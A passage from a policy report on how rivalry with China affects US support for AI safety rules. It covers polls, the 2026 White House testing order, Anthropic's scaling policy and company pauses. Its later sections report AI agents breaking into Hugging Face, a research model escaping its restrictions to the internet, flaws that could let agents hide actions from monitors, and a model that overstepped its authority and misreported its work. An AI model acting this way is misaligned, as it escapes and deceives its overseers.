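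The 62 percent may also have held different beliefs about what strict rules would do. Some may have believed that the rules would hurt American companies and accepted this. Others may have ignored the "even if" clause because they didn't believe it, and so saw little to give up. Asking about a lost lead also assumes that respondents think the United States has one. In the 2019 study, 46 percent of respondents rated American AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent among those who rated Chinese research instead. Views may have changed since then, as the study came years before ChatGPT, but pollsters can't assume that respondents believe in an American lead.

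Changing only the alternative offered in a poll question can also shift the answers a great deal. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre subject to AI safety and security standards. Likewise, a poll that makes deregulation the only alternative to strict rules will find more support for them than one that also offers moderate rules.

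Randomly assigning respondents to versions of the question with and without China would provide the missing comparison. But deleting the clause about China would also remove any mention of the rule's drawback, so separating the two effects would take three versions. The first would describe only a testing rule. The second would add that the rule delays new AI products by six months. The third would mention the same delay and add that Chinese companies could use it to catch up.

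If support in the three groups were 75, 68 and 60 percent, support would have fallen 7 points because of the delay itself and another 8 because of the Chinese threat. The first drop would correspond roughly to the domestic downside of restraint and the second to the downside that depends on the rival. People who think of China without prompting would make the second drop look too small, as with the weapons polls. That drop would still be a better estimate than one from comparing separate polls by different firms.

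### American leadership and international rules

RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 about US and Chinese leadership in AI (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Asked how important US leadership was, 72 percent rated it at least 6 out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was about as strong, with 72 percent rating it at least 6 and 38 percent rating it 10.

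These ratings measure how bad people think a Chinese lead would be, but not how much they think a safety rule would raise the chance of one.

Fear of China doesn't seem to be the only reason Americans want their country to lead in AI. People who were more familiar with AI thought US leadership more important, even after the analysts controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans value leadership because they want to benefit from the technology's opportunities. This is a correlation, however, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may simply learn more about it.

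The survey also asked whom people would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The options were the American government, a foreign government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight at all. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that respondents preferred the multinational and public-private partnerships, although they had earlier rated US dominance as very important. Their preference is more telling because they had already thought about the contest with China when they chose.

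Some respondents may have taken "multinational partnership" to mean a group of American allies that excludes China. Pew Research Center (2025) found that both Republicans and Democrats distrust China to regulate AI effectively. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported and 26 percent opposed coordinating with allies on international standards. When Zhang and Dafoe named China as the partner, 49 percent of the group shown no further message agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate. On average, respondents in that study gave a 48 percent chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values. If they would give Chinese restraint similar odds, many voters could prefer mutual limits and still expect China not to keep to them.

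Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences of this kind with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the US. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, came from government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

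Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time to produce the 12-point gap. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

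People in five of the countries preferred international to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that the United States and China are the two dominant AI powers, and compare the result with research showing that opinion on trade and the environment reflects a country's competitive position.

Rivalry could explain this pattern, but the experiment didn't vary it: no proposal mentioned a foreign competitor or what another country would do. With only two leading powers in the sample, their shared reluctance could have other causes, such as a long-standing attachment to sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who favour international cooperation in general were also more supportive of international AI rules. Varying whether China adopts the same rule would have allowed a direct comparison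 of support for conditional and unilateral restraint.

Respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and most such people are still far from power. But if the difference extends to officials and executives, polls of the public overstate how willing those decision-makers are to accept slower innovation.

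### Hypothetical answers, opt-in panels and sponsors

None of these respondents had to give anything up. Agreeing to cede a lead in AI is easy when no Chinese breakthrough is in the news and no politician is blaming regulators for it. Horowitz similarly argued that leaders and campaigners would shape opinion on autonomous weapons once a real debate began. The respondents' answers are therefore weak evidence of how well support for regulation would hold up after a shock.

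Change Research found its voters through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and through text messages, and the AI Policy Institute bought its sample from online panels that people choose to join. Both then weighted the answers so that groups defined by age, education and past vote counted in the right proportions. But weighting can't correct for traits the pollster didn't measure, and people who answer online surveys for a reward, or click on an advertisement for a survey, may differ from other voters in how they see AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a more reliable but costlier method, a probability-based panel, in which people are invited at random.

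Self-selection biases estimates of the level of support more than estimates of an effect. If a panel contains too many people who worry about AI, it will exaggerate the majority for strict rules. A random split within the same panel would still give a fair estimate of the effect on those people, though perhaps not on everyone else. Careless answers also affect survey results. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, 43 percent of the American respondents failed a demanding test of whether they had read the instructions. Across the seven countries, preferences were slightly stronger among respondents who passed, which suggests that inattentive answers mostly add noise.

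Some poll sponsors also have a stake in the answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens. The poll found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. This finding compares the popularity of two separate aims, so it doesn't show which one voters would give up.

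Doubts about poll sponsors aren't enough to dismiss voters' preference for safety rules, however. A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, reached by telephone or text message, also found that they ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. Pollsters with different methods and audiences have found that most American voters want more regulation of AI, but they provide much less evidence on how much concern about losing the lead to China reduces that support.

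### A reminder of rivalry in China

An experiment in China came closer to testing the effect of rivalry itself. In a publicly registered trial, reported in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly assigned Chinese internet users to be reminded of either the competition with the US in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked how willing the users were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

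The reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies and strengthened the belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. The article's closing summary also includes sharing with the government, but its statement of the main result mentions only companies, which is the safer claim.

Data privacy is related to restraint on AI development, though not the same thing, because it limits what companies can use to train and improve their systems. In a technology race, that limit becomes a strategic disadvantage. The shift in beliefs about data suggests that some respondents became more willing to give up privacy because they thought doing so would help their country compete. If Americans reasoned similarly, a reminder of Chinese progress would reduce their support for rules that limit American companies.

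Lee and colleagues instead favour nationalism as the explanation, because the increase was larger among men and among people with a college education. This evidence is suggestive at best, since these groups differ from others in much more than national feeling. The sanctions reminder also introduced a grievance, and people who read that a foreign government has punished Chinese companies may want to help them out of solidarity, without thinking about who is ahead in AI. The study also measured stated willingness to transfer data, not actual transfers.

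Survey and natural experiments in other countries point in a similar direction. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024), an Oxford thesis covering the UK, Taiwan and Israel, concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces a technological adversary. Those costs can come from competing harder, but also from restraint, as when a government limits profitable exports for security. Voters' response to a costly AI rule when their country has a rival may therefore depend on whether they think the rule helps the rival or helps defend their own country.

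## The White House order on testing AI models, May and June 2026

In May 2026, President Trump had to decide whether to accept a scheme for testing AI models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a nearly identical order in private on 2 June.

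The episode is limited evidence that rivalry makes a powerful decision-maker reject unilateral restraint, because several other explanations also fit it and Trump signed the second version without any promise from China.

### Two versions of one order

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company limited its release. Most of the order directed federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences. The testing section let developers give the government early access to their most powerful models, so that officials could check the models for dangers before others could use them.

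*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the draft and the signed text. They are in the first and last rows of this table.

| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| **Early access for the government** | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| **Developers' participation** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
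| **Mandatory licensing** | No authority for it | No authority for it |
| **Final say on which models qualify** | National Security Agency | National Security Agency |
| **Consultation of NIST, the federal standards institute** | Direct | Through the Secretary of Commerce |

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed text, sets the 30 days as a period before release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Many news reports described it as a period before public release. If the public gets the model after those partners do, the total wait could exceed 30 days.

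Even the draft would have placed little burden on companies. Leading ones already submitted models for voluntary government testing, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) points out. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be, but they accepted that a company taking part in a 90-day review would release its models later than one that stayed out. The delay would put that company at a disadvantage to American competitors that stayed out, as well as to Chinese ones.

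### What changed in twelve days

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the plan. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever because their models kept getting more powerful. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar", was the main opponent and joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

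WIRED mentions no change in the rivalry with China during those twelve days. If there was none, the rivalry alone can't explain why Trump refused in May and agreed in June, though it may explain why he listened to complaints about 90 days.

### Why Trump cancelled the first version

Private conversations give some support to Trump's own explanation. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, citing a senior White House official and another person, that Sacks told the president reviews before release would slow innovation and harm the US in its AI race with China. This is better evidence than a remark to reporters, because Sacks had no public audience to please. It suggests that he at least expected the argument to work on Trump. But Sacks also raised two objections that would apply even without a foreign rival. He said that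 companies were already cooperating, and the night before he had worried that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

If fear of China decided the matter, believing that Chinese companies faced a similar wait would have made 90 days more acceptable to Trump. A record of officials discussing that possibility would strongly support his explanation, but none is public.

Industry lobbying is the second possible explanation. Cai and colleagues report that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90, and the final order came closer to what they wanted. But the industry was divided, and OpenAI supported the draft. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had persuaded Trump not to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta deny this and say Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only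 after he had decided. Phone records could show whether the calls came before his decision, and companies' written comments on the draft would show how closely he followed their requests.

Fear of China can also help lobbying succeed. Semafor attributes the lobbyists' success to allies inside the White House who wanted faster AI development, and adds that people with this view argue regulation could hamstring the US against China. Even if the lobbyists won by using this argument, it is unclear whether they would have failed without it.

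Trump may have postponed the order simply because he dislikes regulation. One source told Axios that this was the main reason, and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he made his remark about China at an event on loosening a rule about refrigerants. Comparing how he treats AI rules with how he treats rules for industries that face no Chinese challenge would help test this explanation. If he rejects both equally often, rivalry with China probably adds little. However, a general dislike of regulation doesn't easily explain why he signed the order in June, unless he thought the shorter review was too weak to count as regulation.

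Disputes inside the administration are the least convincing explanation. Axios reported that a technology industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and that a government official blamed "egos in general". But the signed order left the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, so objections to its role probably weren't decisive. Four people also told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who couldn't attend the ceremony at short notice. That might explain why the White House moved the ceremony, but not why it cut the review by two months.

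Industry objections to the length of the review best explain how the order changed, since the length is almost all that changed. But a president worried about losing time to China would have wanted the same change, so the change fits either explanation.

### Why the missing sixty days are not an estimate

A stated reason is a cause if the decision would have been different without it; otherwise it is only a justification. Trump could have given the same reason either way, since protecting the lead over China is popular with voters. He may also have sincerely feared China but had enough other objections to cancel the order anyway.

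We can't infer from the cut from 90 days to 30 how large a competitive disadvantage Trump saw in safety testing. Suppose, in an invented example, that he values the safety benefit of a review at 10 points, whatever its length, and thinks each day of it does 0.2 points of harm. He would reject the 90-day version, which does 18 points of harm, and sign the 30-day version, which does 6.

If China accounted for 0.15 points of the daily cost, removing the rivalry would leave 0.05. Ninety days would then cost 4.5 points, and Trump would have signed the original draft. If China accounted for only 0.02 points, ninety days without the rivalry would still cost 16.2 points, and he would have rejected the draft anyway. Both assumptions predict what he actually did, but the rivalry changes his decision only under the first.

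Each added day of review probably doesn't set the US back by the same amount. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks called the shorter review period a "game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the 30-day review doesn't slow the US in its competition with China, and Trump's signing the order doesn't show that he would accept any delay for the sake of safety. The 30-day period also falls between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that industry officials wanted, so it may reflect bargaining more than a judgment about China.

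Sacks feared mandatory reviews. If he objected mainly to the precedent, the number of days hardly mattered, and the signed order sets much the same precedent. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

### Who benefits from the race story

People suspected that talk of China was a pretext before this order. Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the story of a race because it helped them win contracts and avoid rules. In 2018, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on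 AI". OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan.

Transformer also retells a New Yorker report about Sam Altman. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

The race story has supported conflicting policies. The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Sacks also wanted America to win, but he argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because cutting China off would encourage it to build its own. Such a flexible argument is easy to use as a justification. But people who sincerely want to win can disagree about how, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

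The perceived cost of restraint depends less on who invented the story than on who believes it. But the interests of the people behind the story are a reason to doubt it, and so to suspect that the actual cost is lower than the perceived one.

Bessent's record is some evidence that his warnings about China are sincere, because an official who talked about China only to avoid rules would be unlikely to have fought for the testing order. *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the warning in its title three weeks after he helped revive the order. In September he went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

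His record also shows that someone can intensely fear a Chinese lead and still support testing. He evidently thinks the loss from such a lead would be enormous, but he may believe that a 30-day review barely changes the chance of it. He may also see testing as protection for American banks and power grids, in which case fear of foreign attacks would be a reason to support it.

### September: "China won't pause"

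Officials resisted more firmly in September, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea and treated leadership in AI as a contest with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays his remarks from Reuters.

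Bessent was blunter, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His prediction leaves open whether China would pause if the US offered to do the same. An American pause would be unilateral if China refused such an offer, but if China accepted, his objection would not apply to a joint pause.

Bessent was willing to talk with China. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the US was open to discussing "shared risks" at talks that weekend, though that is far from offering to slow down. According to WIRED, Bessent's plans to explore a joint framework had waited until the administration settled its domestic policy, so the June order may have made such talks easier.

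These statements are also poor evidence of how much rivalry matters. Johnson believes that companies can regulate themselves, which would be reason enough to oppose a moratorium even if China had no AI industry. Bessent had a domestic concern too. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a House committee large AI companies might capture the regulators and stifle innovation. And a moratorium would cause a far longer delay than a short review, so someone who rejects a moratorium because of China might still accept testing.

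Chinese commentators doubt American motives in turn. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, said that no American company would really slow down and that each just wanted the others to. If Chinese officials think the same, they will discount American offers of conditional restraint, which would make Bessent's prediction more likely to come true.

### China's heavier rules

China's own record is a counterexample to the claim that regulation would hand it the lead in AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that Beijing began regulating AI seriously in 2021, has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for the past four years, and largely caught up with the US in the same period.

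China's most important rule, from 2023, requires companies to register generative AI models and test them before releasing them to the public. Testers ask a model thousands of questions about sensitive topics, including subversion of the state and age discrimination, and it must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Some companies initially waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese companies still narrowed the gap with the United States, despite compulsory delays that could be as long as the voluntary 90-day delay Trump rejected.

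Sheehan thinks policy matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power, and he doesn't claim that the rules helped the Chinese companies. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and resources to build at scale. Chinese regulators also became quicker and more reasonable as they gained experience. Over the past year, American companies have regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes partly to their greater access to capital and computing power.

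Copying may have contributed too. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. If the agencies are right, the companies could have used them for distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country that is behind can catch up this way despite heavy rules, but the leader can't rely on it because there is no stronger model to copy.

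China's experience shows that a heavily regulated country doesn't have to fall behind. Regulation may still have slowed China's progress somewhat, but no one can observe how quickly it would have caught up under lighter rules.

A developer can teach a model to refuse political questions, or filter its answers, without necessarily making it worse at mathematics or programming. Because China's 2023 rule applies to release, a company waiting for approval can keep training its next model. A cap on computing power or a pause in training would stop that work, so China's record is weak evidence of how much such limits would set a country back.

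It is a better guide to the burden of Trump's order, which also applied to the release of models, not their training. The comparison is imperfect because the American tests check whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. That ability is hard to separate from general programming skill, so a rule that made companies remove it could burden them more than censorship burdens Chinese developers. Neither version of the order required companies to remove any abilities.

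Sheehan's facts could also help show whether officials oppose a 90-day review because of China or cite China to justify a position they hold for other reasons. An official who opposes the review only because Chinese companies would gain time should mind it less after learning that those companies have also waited months for approval. An official whose view doesn't change may have already known this, may think censorship tests are irrelevant, or may have had other reasons all along.

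## Companies that pledged to pause, and companies that paused

Neither version of Trump's order could force an American company to hold back a model, so companies decide for themselves when to stop. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause could make the world less safe if its competitors carried on. Over the next nine months, OpenAI and then Anthropic halted work on their most advanced models anyway, without any commitment from a rival.

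### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 others that have since adopted similar policies.

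Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, took effect in May 2025 and was more specific. It said what Anthropic would do if a model needed protection against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers that the company could not yet provide. If another model in training was at least as capable, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", its name for that level of protection.

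Even this promise had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the overall danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge that overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

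Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reversed the earlier default and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

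An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which the company defined in that version as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Does Anthropic commit to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong safety case or no longer has a significant lead |
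| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

Anthropic's own table does not include the last row, which describes the close race in which worries about unilateral restraint are greatest. In the first row, Anthropic promises unilateral restraint while it is far enough ahead to wait without being overtaken. In the second, its restraint depends on strong evidence about *every* competitor at that level, so one secretive developer, in China or in California, could be enough to release it from the commitment.

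A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the old text had clearly presented itself as unconditional. The footnote shows that the old policy was never entirely unconditional, but the commenter is right about the size of the change. Previously, Anthropic would pause unless a reckless rival gave it a reason not to. Now it promises a delay only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

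Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover.

The rewrite is only weak evidence that competition raised the perceived cost of restraint. Anthropic gives competition as its reason, but it had others. Two weeks earlier, it had admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it liked. A company that sees a burdensome obligation approaching may want to escape it even if it has no rivals. But a company that only wanted freedom from its obligations had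 no need to keep the commitments in the first two rows of the table. Keeping them suggests that competition shaped the policy, though only weakly, because a commitment that rarely applies is easy to keep.

OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By that spring, both companies had stated in writing that they could lower their standards in response to a less careful competitor.

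### Four halts in four months

The first halt in the table followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic postponed pre-training, an earlier stage that is usually the first step in turning a company's research into a product.

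| | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | Resumed |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
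| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | OpenAI plans to build on it |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Stronger security and alignment | Due to start in January |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two-week pause in August, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and a significant number of these tasks were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

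OpenAI's September pause began after a model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two and a half hours. The company then had teams of agents look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI admitting that the agents found several, including routes from one system to another and to the live internet.

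OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A company that alone decides when its pause ends can keep the pause short, and worry about competitors gives it a reason to do so.

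OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped, in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In tests, Astra sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, or gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged "a trade-off". Mint describes a choice between a model that persists with hard tasks and one that stays within its limits.

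Customers also don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was partly quality control. OpenAI didn't give up everything it had invested, either. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which also relays the Journal's report, adds that the company plans to reuse the model's base for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series.

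Anthropic's delay came two months later. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved pre-training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A halt to releases would affect sales much sooner than a delay in pre-training, during which a company can keep selling its current models and releasing improved versions of them.

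### When an incident outweighs competition

These halts refute the strongest form of the argument from rivalry, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop on its own. But competition may still have led each company to stop later, or for a shorter time, than it would have without rivals.

OpenAI's two training pauses may simply show that a serious incident can outweigh competition. In the example from the start of this report, restraint had a perceived cost of 13 under low rivalry and 28 under high rivalry. Suppose a company pauses whenever it expects the safety benefit to exceed that cost. If it expects a benefit of 10, it continues at either level of rivalry, and if an escaped agent raises the expected benefit to 40, it pauses at either level. Rivalry changes the decision only when the expected benefit is between 13 and 28, so an observer who sees a company pause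 after a major incident cannot tell whether the perceived cost was 13 or 28.

OpenAI itself also benefited from stopping. An agent that gets loose can break into other organisations, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each of them could sue, and each case gives governments a reason to step in, so a company that thought only of its profits might have stopped too.

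Anthropic's delay is more informative because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted it. However, the company was under pressure from former supporters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

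Amodei (2026) also believes that restraint can benefit the company that practises it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a company that delays regains part of what it loses through better staff and a better reputation, and competition for talent encourages restraint. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

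### What each would do alone

In September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic took the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. It could not take the other two steps alone, and Trump and the Speaker of the House rejected a slowdown.

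In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law and announced what Anthropic would do before any law existed. Three of his proposals have both a unilateral and a general version that can be compared.

| | Anthropic alone | Proposed for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Already at work in the company | Required by law |
| **Wait before a new model helps to build the next** | 14 days, as a trial | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
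| **Checks before training** | A delay of at least six weeks to meet a higher internal standard | Mandatory risk assessment, with regulators able to block training |

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait alone, which is what one would expect if he thought competitors made each extra day of waiting more harmful to the company. The difference of 46 to 76 days is not a reliable measure of that effect, for the same reason that the sixty days dropped from Trump's order are not. Anthropic describes its version as a trial, and companies often start trials small for practical reasons.

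Because of China, Amodei would accept only limited restraint even if others joined. He regards a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The delay therefore fits his position that companies should slow down but keep going. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), but it has not yet said what limit, if any, the framework will contain.

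Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had joined Amodei's call for slower development, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. This is a small example of restraint spreading between competitors, as Amodei hoped, but OpenAI gives up little by making the pledge, because evaluators need not delay anything. OpenAI's longest restraint, the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, was not a response to anything Anthropic had done.

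### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

A company could set up the controls, hire the auditor and appoint the committee without delaying any model. An auditor who finds a serious problem may make a pause more likely, and because the Accord puts all the signatories under similar scrutiny, none of them loses much to the others by accepting it. But the signatories don't promise to slow down if the others do. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Scripps News points out that his November proposals go further, with risk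 assessments for models that companies use only internally, mandatory outside testing and limits on self-improvement.

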